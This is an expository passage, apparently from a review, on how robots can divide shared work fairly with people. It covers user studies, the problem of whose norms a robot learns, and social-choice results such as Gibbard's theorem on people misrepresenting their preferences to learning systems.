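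The robot could also do as much of the work as it can. This suits work that people only want to avoid, but it can be slow. Here the robot would need six minutes to clear the table alone, compared with four if B took eight items. A robot half as fast would need twelve minutes alone. Lagomarsino and colleagues also warn that giving a robot too much authority can leave people disengaged from the task.

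The remaining answer lets people keep the work they value. If B likes arranging the glasses and hates scraping plates, a fair robot would scrape the plates, regardless of how many items each of them handled. In the restaurant videos that Chang and colleagues made for their 2021 study, Chris is best at moving boxes, and the robot moves boxes too. One viewer objected that it had "robbed Chris of his chance to do only what he was good at". A robot can't learn what its new partner enjoys from recordings of other people, so it has to ask or let the partner choose first.

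### Dividing help among several people

When a robot helps two or more people, its choices can be unfair to one person compared with another, whatever one thinks a robot owes to a single partner.

Suppose A and B each have 12 items to handle, and each item takes A one unit of effort and B three. The robot has time to take eight items in total. If it takes four from each, both have eight left, so A spends 8 units and B spends 24. If it takes all eight from B, A has 12 left and B has four, so each spends 12 units. The robot can equalize their effort only by helping B alone, but A may just see that the robot never came over to help.

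People respond to how a robot distributes help and resources. Chang and colleagues describe an experiment by Malte Jung and co-workers in which a robot handed out blocks to people building a tower. When the robot distributed the blocks unequally, participants were less satisfied with their team's relationships.

### Setting a limit or a price

A robot that plans a division of labour usually has to weigh fairness against speed. The designer can set a fairness limit and have the robot find the fastest plan within it, or combine fairness and speed into one score for the robot to maximise.

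Say the robot is working with B, and the designer limits B's effort to 18 units. B can then move at most six items, and the fastest plan is 18/6, which takes 4.5 minutes. The alternative is to put a price on effort. The robot would minimise

minutes until the table is clear + w · (B's effort)

where w is the number of minutes the designer would give up to save B one unit. Starting from 16/8, each item the robot takes from B adds a quarter of a minute and saves three units. This is worthwhile if 3w is above 0.25. At w = 0.08 the robot stays at 16/8, and at w = 0.09 it takes everything. No value of w makes 18/6 its favourite, because every item offers the same exchange.

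A limit can produce intermediate divisions, but it may be impossible to meet. For instance, if eight of the items must go to B, no plan keeps B within 18 units. The robot then needs a rule for which limit to relax. A penalty for unfairness always produces a plan, but a large enough gain in speed can outweigh any amount of unfairness.

Chang and colleagues cite an example of a limit from earlier work by Houston Claure and co-workers, in which a robot chose which of two team-mates would play Tetris and had to choose each of them at or above a minimum rate. The weaker players trusted the robot more when it gave them more turns.

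### Making the human's part clear

A fair division helps little if the new partner can't tell which tasks are theirs. The robot and its partner may both reach for the same plate, or each may leave it for the other. In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, Soheil Habibian and Dylan Losey look for legible allocations, which a person can infer from the robots' movements.

An allocation θ says who does which subtask, and ξ is the path the robots take. P(θ | ξ) is the probability that an observer would give to θ after seeing ξ. It is calculated with Bayes' rule, assuming that observers expect robots to head towards their targets. If a robot's hand is 3 decimetres from both a plate and a jug, an observer can't tell which one it is reaching for. If the hand moves to 2 decimetres from the plate and 4 from the jug, the odds at that moment become e² to 1 in favour of the plate, so the observer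 can be 88% sure that the robot is reaching for the plate.

When a person is only watching, the robots choose the allocation and path with the highest P(θ | ξ). A person taking part only needs to know their own job, so the robots add up the probabilities of all allocations that give the person the same job. Suppose there are three balls to clear. The person thinks there is a 45% chance that the left robot will take ball 1 and the right robot ball 3, and a 45% chance of the reverse. The person can then be 90% sure that ball 2 is theirs.

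Habibian and Losey add fairness in a similar way. If f_i is the fairness score of agent i, using either equal counts or equal distance, then for an observer the robots maximise

Σ f_i(θ, ξ) + P(θ | ξ)

where the sum covers every agent in the team, robots included. For a person who takes part, they maximise

f_H(θ, ξ) + Σ P(θ′ | ξ)

where f_H is the fairness score of the human alone, and the sum covers the allocations θ′ that give the human the same job as θ.

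The difference matters when there are several robots. Suppose a person and two robots have six items to move, and the person moves two. Then f_H is 0 whether the robots move two each or one of them moves all four. The formula for observers gives 0 if the robots move two each and −4 if one moves all four. With one robot and one person, the formulas agree about counts, because if the person moves more than half, the robot falls short of half by the same amount.

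Both formulas penalise giving the person too little work as much as giving them too much. At the table, the human's score is −12 whether the robot takes all 24 items or none. The formulas therefore build in the equal-shares answer to the substitution problem. They also leave out speed, and the balance between their two terms depends on the units. Clarity is measured as a probability, which can't exceed 1, so one extra item outweighs almost any gain in clarity. If f_H uses distance, 30 centimetres of extra travel counts as 0.3 in metres but as 30 in centimetres.

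### Watching a robot team and working with one

Habibian and Losey tested these ideas in two online studies with 50 people each and a laboratory study with 11. In the first online study, people watched simulated teams and guessed what each member was doing. They guessed better when the teams were legible than when the teams aimed only to finish quickly. They also chose the legible team in 111 of 150 comparisons when asked which team they would join in a game where the agents move to targets.

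The second online study compared legible teams that were fair with legible teams that were not. Participants chose the fair team 77% of the time when fairness meant equal numbers of subtasks (p < .001). When it meant equal distances, they chose it 47% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance (p = .271). The study tested each definition in a different game, so the game may explain part of the difference.

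In the laboratory, people worked with two robot arms to clear three tennis balls. They watched the arms move, pressed a button to pause the arms once they knew which ball was theirs, and picked it up. With legible teams, they identified the right ball more often, but no sooner. They then compared fair and unfair teams. One unfair team left the person the farthest ball instead of the closest, and another left them two balls instead of one. On a seven-point scale, participants preferred the fair teams under both definitions of fairness, F(1,10) = 40.06, p < .001. The partial eta squared was 0.80, meaning that the type of team accounts for 80% of the variation left after removing each person's general tendency to rate high or low.

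That is a very large effect, even for a small study, but fairness may not have caused it. In both comparisons, the fair team also gave the person less work, so someone who cared only about their own comfort would have made the same choices. Habibian and Losey could have separated fairness from self-interest by including a team that cleared all three balls itself. Their formula rates that team as unfair as one that leaves the person two balls, but a participant who only wanted less work would have liked it best.

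### A robot that makes an effort

In an earlier experiment, Chang, Pope and colleagues (*Defining Fairness in Human-Robot Teams*, 2020) studied a robot working with a single person. Thirty participants each worked with four versions of the robot to sort items from a table into bins. The work consisted of solving mathematical problems, which the robot did well, and moving objects, which it did slowly.

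The versions differed in fluency and effort. A fluent robot timed its actions to follow the person's, while a non-fluent one solved a problem every two seconds regardless. A robot that showed effort also moved objects as fast as it could, while one that didn't left the moving to the person. Effort raised the fairness ratings by 27%. The version with effort but without fluency gave the best balance between perceived fairness and efficiency. Participants' comments reflected two ideas of fairness. One was that people and robots should do what they are good at, and the other was that they should take equal shares of each kind of task.

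Chang and colleagues conclude that how hard the robot seems to work matters more than how it divides the tasks. Their study design doesn't establish this, because a robot that moves objects also leaves fewer for the person. One could test the claim by comparing two robots that move the same number of objects, one of which appears to struggle. If people rated the struggling robot as fairer, designers could make a robot seem fair without reducing anyone's work.

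### When one unfairness colours another

The 2021 study tested whether people can judge different kinds of fairness separately. Ninety-five people each watched one of four one-minute animations in which Chris, Pat and a robot prepared a restaurant, completing six tasks each. Depending on the animation, the robot either spent equal time on Chris's and Pat's kinds of task or worked alongside Chris only. Chris and Pat either did equal shares of the tasks they were best at, or Pat did all of Pat's and Chris did only half of his.

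The viewers rated the robot's fairness from 1 to 7. The bracketed figures in the table are the gaps measured in standard deviations, calculated from the means and spreads that Chang and colleagues report.

| What viewers rated | Robot's time: equal / unequal | Best tasks: equal / unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the robot's time | 5.59 / 4.17 (0.74) | 5.33 / 4.51 (0.42) |
| Fairness in letting people do their best tasks | 5.55 / 4.11 (0.71) | 5.61 / 4.14 (0.73) |

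Viewers noticed the kind of unfairness they were asked about, but the other kind also affected their ratings. When they rated whether people could do the tasks they did best, the robot's unequal division of its time lowered their ratings almost as much as unequal access to those tasks did. One viewer reasoned that Pat, who got no help, must have spent longer on the flowers, although every task took the same time.

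If this holds generally, a robot that has learned to divide items fairly could still seem unfair because it always stands next to A. B might then complain about how the items are divided when the real cause is where the robot stands.

Chang and colleagues argue that observers judge fairness much as participants do, and cite research on how people take another's perspective. Habibian and Losey's results give some reason for doubt, since unequal distances bothered people who took part but not people who watched.

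### How judgements change during a job

Most studies ask people to judge fairness only at the end of an interaction. In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction*, Claure, Candon and colleagues (2024) also asked during the interaction. Forty people played a version of the video game *Space Invaders* against a robot called Shutter. A second robot, Nao, could help either player by shooting enemies on that player's side of the screen. Participants earned an extra dollar for each game they won.

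Each game lasted two minutes. In the first, Nao divided its help equally. In the other two, it helped only one player for either the first or the second minute, and divided its help equally for the rest. Half of the participants were always the favoured player, and the other half always saw Nao favour Shutter. After each game, participants watched a recording that stopped at the beginning, middle and end. At each stop, they rated from 1 to 5 how fair Nao's support for them had been up to that point. They then rated the whole game.

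| Minute of one-sided help | Beginning | Middle | End | Whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 | 1.60 |
| Second | 2.82 | 3.28 | 1.82 | 1.63 |

The game with equal help had an overall rating of 3.48. Ratings fell after the one-sided minute, whenever it came. A minute of equal help afterwards raised the average only from 1.92 to 2.22, which is not a significant recovery. This may be because equal help doesn't compensate the player who missed out earlier. A robot that notices it has overloaded B might therefore have to do more than half of the remaining work, though Claure and colleagues didn't test this.

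Claure and colleagues expected late unfairness to affect the rating of the whole game more than early unfairness, but it did not. They suggest that the games may have been too short, or that watching the recording refreshed people's memories. In both games, the overall rating was also lower than any of the ratings along the way. A robot that averaged its partner's reactions during a job would therefore overestimate the partner's rating of the whole job.

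People who benefited from the one-sided help also rated it as unfair. At the stops in the recording, their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who lost out. They rated the whole game somewhat more leniently (2.45 against 1.96), but this difference could be due to chance (p = .07). With 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, the results suggest that people object to unequal help for reasons beyond their own loss, which the tennis-ball experiment could not show.

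Claure and colleagues also looked for signs a robot could use to predict when people feel unfairly treated. For participants who saw Shutter favoured, predictions based only on whether they thought Nao's strategy had reduced their chances of success worked well. These predictions identified 91% of the moments participants rated as unfair, and 86% of the moments identified had been rated unfair. Adding participants' answers about whether Nao could have acted otherwise and whether it had acted inappropriately made the predictions miss about a third of the unfair moments. But people answered all these questions at the same stops, so the answers may have influenced each other.

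Participants rated their moral trust in Nao at about 2.6 after one-sided help, compared with 4.2 after equal help. But they marked 41% of the questions about moral trust as not applicable to a robot, compared with 5% of the questions about its performance. People may therefore resent how a robot treats them without believing it has wronged them.

### Role allocation in 2025 and 2026

The researchers programmed the robots' behaviour in these user studies, and none of the robots had learned a fairness norm by watching people. The same is largely true of workplace systems for role allocation, the engineering term for assigning jobs to people and robots.

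Lagomarsino and colleagues group recent systems by what guides their decisions. Some protect the worker's body, including one that scores posture and gives tasks to the robot when the strain passes a safe limit. Others respond to mental load, stress or trust, which they may estimate from signals such as the heartbeat. Still others consider task complexity, or combine several of these criteria with speed. In one system, a person can say "I have a headache", and a language model raises the penalty for giving them any task that would make it worse.

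A few of the criteria come close to fairness. One system moves tasks to the robot when the human is too tired or when the workload is unbalanced, and another includes load balance among its objectives. But the designers decide what counts as balanced. An ergonomic limit protects B from injury, but B could still do more than A without exceeding it.

Some systems learn from people, but they don't learn a fairness norm. One estimates what a person is capable of from how past tasks turned out. Another penalises assigning a task to someone who keeps refusing it. A third watches videos of a person assembling a product and works out which steps can happen at the same time, so that the robot can do one while the person does another. Lagomarsino and colleagues name no role-allocation system that learns a fairness norm, but their review isn't systematic, so one may exist. They describe it as an open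 challenge to define cost functions so that the roles benefit both the human and the robot, as they would among people.

Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning*, instead let the human choose how to divide the work. Fourteen people each worked with a robot arm to assemble two figures from 14 flat pieces. In one condition, the system assigned seven pieces to the person and seven to the robot. In the other, people took whichever pieces they liked and could tell the robot what to do, and the robot adapted to their choices.

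When people could choose freely, they placed an average of 8.7 of the 14 pieces. If fairness means equal counts, this was less fair to them than the assigned split, but 12 of the 14 participants preferred it. They also felt less frustrated, finished sooner and spent less time waiting. These results favour letting people keep the work they want, at least when it is light and takes only a few minutes. They don't show that people wanted to do more than half. The robot worked at a fixed pace, so a quick person would end up with more pieces, and people may just have enjoyed giving it orders. Merlo and colleagues didn't ask participants whether either division was fair.

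To choose its next piece, the robot multiplies several costs for each piece and takes the one with the lowest product above zero. A piece has a higher cost if it is close to the person's hand. The robot multiplies a piece's cost by 0.01 if the person asks the robot to place it, and by 100 if the person wants to place it themselves. A cost of zero rules a piece out, for instance when someone has already placed it.

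Merlo and colleagues say designers can add other costs, so a learned fairness norm could in principle be one. But multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change which piece has the lowest cost, so a penalty on the robot's total share would have no effect. The factor of 100 also doesn't reserve a piece for the person. If B says the six glasses are B's to arrange, the robot will clear everything else first and then start on the glasses. To leave them for B, the designer would have to set their cost to zero.

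## Whose norms are learned

A robot learns fairness only from the people somebody chose to record. Somebody also has to decide what the robot should do when those people disagree. These decisions can change how the robot divides work even if every recording is accurate.

### Choosing whom to record

Oliveira and colleagues recruited their 300 players through websites where people do short paid tasks. About two-thirds came from Prolific, which let the researchers screen people precisely. The median age was 28. Recruiting this way is practical, but a retirement home's kitchen robot trained on these players would learn mostly from people decades younger than its users.

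In their survey of robot learning, Londoño and colleagues describe similar problems elsewhere, such as a hospital robot that developers tested mainly on healthy people. They also report that robotics research groups often lack diversity, so a small, homogeneous group decides which data to use and which populations to analyse.

Some people do much of the work but never appear in a recording. Suppose two equally able waiters have 48 items to clear at the end of the evening. They clear 12 each and leave 24 for a cleaner who comes after the camera is off. The recording shows a 12/12 split, which is fair by every measure that compares only the two waiters. A robot that takes one waiter's place will learn to leave half the work to someone it has never seen. More recordings of the evening shift won't correct this. The designer has to find out who else does the job and count the items left when the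 recording ends.

### Sorting people into groups

Oliveira and colleagues grouped their players as White or Latino, using "Latino" for anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there. They could have sorted the same 300 people by gender, into 205 women and 95 men, or by politics, into 141 on the left, 101 in the centre and 58 on the right. They note that gender and politics also influenced how players behaved. Grouping the same recordings in these ways would have produced a "women's agent" or a "left-wing agent", and a left-wing Latino woman would have had three agents that supposedly shared her values.

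Broad groups hide differences between their members. Londoño and colleagues define aggregation bias as drawing wrong conclusions about one group from observations of others. Narrow groups avoid some of this bias but leave little data on each one. Only about 27 of the players were both Latino and on the political right, and dividing them further by gender would leave even smaller groups.

### When recordings conflict

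Suppose a robot has recordings of 100 pairs clearing the table. In 60 of them the partners split the items 12/12, and in the other 40 they split them 18/6. All 100 pairs could be aiming for equal effort if the partners in the 60 are equally able and one partner in each of the 40 has a bad shoulder. The robot could discover this only if it knew what each person can do as well as how many items they cleared.

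Now suppose that every pair is like A and B, and that 60 pairs follow equal counts and 40 follow equal effort. The mean division is 14.4/9.6, which no pair follows. It doesn't equalise counts, effort or time. A moves nearly five more items than B, and B spends 28.8 units of effort to A's 14.4.

A learner can arrive at this division without anyone deciding to compromise. If its loss is the squared distance between its prediction and each recorded division, the best single prediction is the mean, whereas if the loss is the unsquared distance, it is the median, which is 12/12. The choice of loss, which the designer may regard as a technical setting, therefore determines whether the 40 pairs influence the prediction.

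| How the robot combines the recordings | Division (A/B) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 14.4/9.6 |
| Median, or most common division | 12/12 |
| Smallest worst disappointment | 15/9 |
| One pair drawn at random for each job | 12/12 in 60% of jobs, 18/6 in 40% |
| A separate policy for each group | 12/12 for one group, 18/6 for the other |

"Disappointment" here means how far a division is from the one a pair demonstrated. At 15/9, every pair is three items away from its own division, and no other division has a smaller maximum distance.

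The designer also has to decide whether to give equal weight to each pair or to each recording. If the 60 pairs each recorded two jobs and the 40 pairs each recorded five, 200 of the 320 recordings would show 18/6. The median recording would then show 18/6, although most pairs prefer 12/12.

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model on many people's judgements. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys this work using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) pairs common training losses with the voting rules they resemble. One of these losses works much like a Borda count, in which an option earns points for every option a voter ranks below it.

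### How much people's norms differ

Whom the robot watches matters more because people's fairness norms differ considerably, even within one population. Fehr and Schmidt's model gives a rough idea of this variation in the ultimatum game. With the values they chose to fit the experiments, 30% of people accept any offer, 30% reject offers below a quarter of the money, 30% reject offers below a third, and 10% reject offers below about 44%.

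Studies of children suggest that some concerns are widespread. According to *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013), which tested children aged four to nine, an aversion to getting less than someone else emerges at around four, and an aversion to getting more at around eight. *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion* (Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) studied 120 Finnish children aged four to eight. Those aged five and older preferred throwing something away to keeping more than their share. In another task, each child divided five erasers among themselves, a sibling, a peer and a stranger, so they could divide them equally only by throwing one away.

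*Reward type influences adults' rejections of inequality* summarises earlier research which found that people in different cultures follow fairness norms and enforce them on others, and that children in diverse groups develop these concerns in broadly the same way. But the groups differ in when the concerns appear and in how much they favour merit or equality. Suppose A moves 16 of the 24 items, B moves 8, and they receive €12 for the job. An equal split gives each of them €6, while a split by merit gives A €8 and B €4. A group could strongly condemn unfairness and still reject the split that another group considers fair.

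These studies concern how people share rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about sharing work, but they do suggest which recordings are most informative. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* points out that people also refuse a smaller share when nobody else's share is at stake, perhaps just because they are frustrated at getting less than they could. Giving up an advantage is clearer evidence of a concern for fairness, because self-interest can't explain it. By this reasoning, A taking items from B is more informative to a learner than B handing items to A.

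This supports Oliveira and colleagues' decision to train their agents only on demonstrations from the chef with the nearby onions, but these agents learn nothing about what people without an advantage think they are owed.

### Adopting the community's norms

Oliveira and colleagues argue that an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in, because behaviour that one culture accepts may be unacceptable in another. They object to building one set of values into every system. They note that people find it hard to accept other cultures' values, and call for some intellectual humility in designing AI. They want agents to keep learning after deployment because cultures change.

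The best argument for this position may be that a fixed rule isn't neutral either. A company that programs every robot to split tasks equally by number imposes that norm on households that share work by effort, without giving them a say.

One objection is that a community may have no single norm to adopt. In a care home, the residents, staff and owners could all want different things from the same robot. Oliveira and colleagues can reply that their method at least makes the learned values visible. Anyone with access to the reward function can look up how much the agent values an onion on the bridge, and check again as it keeps learning. This helps people notice a problem, but it doesn't settle whose complaint should prevail.

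A more serious objection is that communities discriminate. Oliveira and colleagues accept this, and compare the danger to that of children acquiring racial biases by watching adults. They propose filters to block behaviour that is discriminatory or violates the laws or principles of the society where the agent operates, but they leave open who decides what counts as discriminatory. If the community decides, a custom that nearly everyone accepts will pass the filters.

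### Setting limits from outside

Hurtado and colleagues at Freiburg think that robots' imitation of people needs limits. They argue that people inherit unjust customs along with good ones, so a robot that learns social behaviour from real observations may reproduce discrimination. They want robots to have a positive influence on how people treat each other.

They say that robots should be sensitive to local customs, and warn that a robot designed and tested in one region may serve people badly in another. Their position is fairly close to that of Oliveira and colleagues, who would also accept some limits. The two groups would probably disagree about a community where, say, women move 18 of the 24 items and equally able men move six, if this is legal and local people don't object. A robot that adopts the community's norm would continue this custom unless it had a limit set from outside.

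Critics can object that an outside limit is also somebody's norm. Hurtado and colleagues write that fairness depends on context, location and culture, and part of their answer is that under-represented groups should help develop the robot. Londoño and colleagues propose that robots should avoid only gross unfairness, which offers another answer because it leaves most of the decision to the people using the robot.

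Somebody must also have the authority to change the limit. If the owner can switch it off, an employer who owns the robot could do so whenever work is late. If only the manufacturer can change it, an employee whose physiotherapist recommends more lifting couldn't raise it. The people around the robot may contradict each other, so letting them correct it, as Londoño and colleagues suggest, doesn't settle who should have this authority.

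### Combining preferences by an explicit procedure

A designer can adopt a procedure for settling disagreements instead of choosing one norm for everyone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem as a game in which one robot assists several people, called principals, who may want very different things. The robot doesn't know at first what they want.

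In the version closest to learning from demonstrations, each person i has a private reward function R_i and gives the robot one demonstration. The robot then tries to choose the course of action τ that maximises

W(R_1(τ), …, R_N(τ))

where W is a rule for combining the rewards. A utilitarian rule adds them up, and an egalitarian rule takes the smallest, like the maximin rule. Fickinger and colleagues mainly use the sum.

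Each person wants the best result for themselves, while the robot aims for the best result for the group, so people have a reason to misrepresent their wishes. Suppose A and B are teaching a robot to divide their future jobs. A wants 12/12 and B wants 18/6. Each demonstrates a division by sorting the items into two piles, and the robot adopts the average, which is 15/9 if both are honest.

B can do better by showing 24/0, because the average of 12/12 and 24/0 is 18/6. But if A expects this, A can show 0/24, and the average becomes 12/12. B can't exaggerate any further, so A gets the split A wanted, but only because A had more room to exaggerate. The robot has learned from two demonstrations that neither person considers fair.

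Fickinger and colleagues show that the maximum entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues has this weakness, because it matches the average features of the pooled demonstrations. A strategic person therefore aims for a demonstration with the features

N · (the features they want) − (the sum of everyone else's features)

For B, this is 2 × 18 − 12 = 24 items for A, as in the example.

In an earlier paper of the same title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) tested this on two simulated people in a five-by-six grid. The squares had three features, and each path lasted up to 40 steps. The robot pooled the two paths, inferred one reward function and planned its own route. The second person's weights on the features were 0.9, 1 and 0. When the first person cared only about the first feature, which the second person also liked, the second person did best by being honest. When the first person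 cared only about the third feature, the program found a better path for the second person than the one they would have taken alone. The later paper reports that finding such a path takes very little computing time, so people can't rely on the difficulty of the calculation to keep others honest.

### What Gibbard's theorem rules out

A better procedure might make honesty the best choice for everyone. Fickinger and colleagues use a 1978 theorem by Allan Gibbard to show how few procedures can do this. They call a procedure straightforward if each person has a demonstration that is at least as good for them as any other, whatever the others do. The theorem applies under these conditions:

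- There is a finite number of possible courses of action.
- The robot chooses on the basis of the demonstrations, possibly with some element of chance.
- Nobody restricts what people may want, and no money changes hands.
- People care about how their demonstrations affect the robot, and little or nothing about the demonstrations themselves.
- Each demonstration is "versatile", meaning that it is the best choice for a whole range of similar preferences and not just for one exact set of values.

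Under these conditions, every straightforward procedure is a lottery over two kinds of simpler procedure. In one kind, only two outcomes are possible. In the other, one person alone chooses from a fixed set of options, which may themselves involve chance. If a straightforward procedure involves no chance, it must either allow only two outcomes or make one person a dictator.

The theorem shows that no acceptable-looking procedure, such as averaging or majority voting among several divisions, can guarantee that honesty is always the best strategy. It doesn't show that people will lie, or that they know enough about each other to benefit from lying.

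Fickinger and colleagues consider the remaining procedures unacceptable, which seems too strict for household chores. Drawing one pair at random for each job is a lottery over one-person choices, so the theorem allows it. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because a pair's demonstration matters only when the robot draws that pair. Over many jobs, the robot follows the 40 pairs who favour 18/6 40% of the time.

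However, a random draw can miss a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options:

| Option | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's favourite | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Middle option | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Second person's favourite | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A robot that only sees people demonstrate their favourites cannot learn that the middle option has the highest total. If both people valued the middle option at 0.1, they would give the same demonstrations, but it would be the worst choice. Likewise, recordings of 12/12 and 18/6 don't show whether people would welcome 15/9 as a compromise or dislike it as much as the other side's norm.

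### Giving demonstrations real consequences

Fickinger and colleagues suggest a way around the theorem. If people demonstrate by doing real work, a misleading demonstration costs them something. Each person then maximises

β · (reward from their own demonstration) + (reward from what the robot does)

where β is how much the demonstration matters to them relative to the robot's later behaviour. When rewards are whole numbers up to M, they state that every procedure becomes straightforward if β is greater than M. For a single choice, the reason is simple. Lying costs at least β and gains at most M.

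Smaller values of β also reduce the incentive to lie. Suppose three people vote on three options, the most popular one wins, and the robot breaks ties at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two have voted for the second and third of these, one each. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while a vote for the second choice secures 0.4. If voting also means doing the chosen option oneself, with β = 1, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and lying is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.80. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie falls from a third to a ninth.

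In the simulated grid, the second person became honest when β was above 100, and total welfare increased. The threshold of 100 is hard to interpret because the program measured the robot's behaviour by a squared distance between features rather than by the person's actual reward.

The approach has two weaknesses for shared work. First, a robot may divide a household's chores for years after learning from a few evenings, which makes β very small. Second, honesty doesn't guarantee fairness. In the model, a demonstration's direct consequences fall on the demonstrator, but at a real table they also fall on the partner. A selfish person who leaves all 24 items to the partner honestly demonstrates a preference and benefits immediately.

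Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such comments have consequences. But people who fear consequences may hide what they want. An employee who knows that the manager will see a recording of the demonstration may divide the work the way the manager prefers.

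### Medians and their cost

Another way around the theorem is to limit the kinds of preferences people can have. Suppose people disagree only about how many items A should move, and each person has one favourite number and likes others less the further they are from it. Nobody can then bring the median closer to their favourite by exaggerating. If the 40 pairs showed 24/0 instead of 18/6, they would move the mean from 14.4 to 16.8, but the median would stay at 12. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences about real tasks are usually this simple.

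In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a related method in which people compare pairs of behaviours instead of demonstrating one. They prove that under an existing method, a single dishonest person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, this person exaggerates a preference about something nobody cares about. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method that makes honesty the best choice achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare for k people.

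Their own method estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature and uses the median weights, allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates. Under extra assumptions, people gain little by lying, and the result approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. One of these assumptions, that the robot can adjust each feature independently, fails at the table if the features are items, minutes and effort, because the number of identical items A moves determines all three.

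### Minorities with little statistical weight

Londoño and colleagues warn against making people uncomfortable because they belong to a minority "with little statistical weight". Suppose only five of the 100 pairs favour 18/6. They raise the mean by 0.3 items, to 12.3 for A. They don't change the median, and wouldn't even if there were 49 of them. A random draw selects their preferred split in one job out of twenty.

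The rule that minimises the worst disappointment still gives 15/9, because it doesn't depend on how many people hold each view. This protects small minorities, but it also gives great power to anyone who exaggerates. If one pair shows 24/0, the result becomes 18/6 for everybody. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an existing method that tries to help the worst-off person can be manipulated.

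A separate policy for the minority would give those five pairs the division they want, but the robot would have to identify who belongs to the minority and would have only five pairs to learn from. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists as unsolved the problem of protecting minority values without excessive personalisation and without letting people manipulate the models for particular groups.

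The imbalance can also grow after deployment. In their survey, Londoño and colleagues describe feedback loops in which a system that interacts mostly with one group becomes increasingly tailored to that group. If the five pairs stop using the robot because it divides work badly for them, it will collect even fewer recordings of the division they prefer.

### Norms accepted by the people they disadvantage

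None of these procedures helps when everyone demonstrates the same unfair division. If every woman in the community moves 18 items and every man moves six, the mean, the median and the random draw all assign each woman 18. The demonstrations don't conflict, and nobody has lied. Adopting the community's norm has the same result, so only a limit set from outside the community would change it.

The women may have good reasons for the split, such as the men doing all the cooking. Or they may dislike it but follow it because they expect others to follow it, as Bicchieri's account of social norms allows. A designer could ask each woman privately which division she would choose if nobody would criticise her for it. The answers could show that the norm has much less support than the recordings suggest, though some women might still defend it.

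For those cases, the robot could have a limit that only the person protected by it may waive. A woman could then choose to move 18 items, but her partner or employer couldn't make that choice for her. Someone could still pressure her to waive the limit, so the robot would have to let her restore it at any time without giving a reason.
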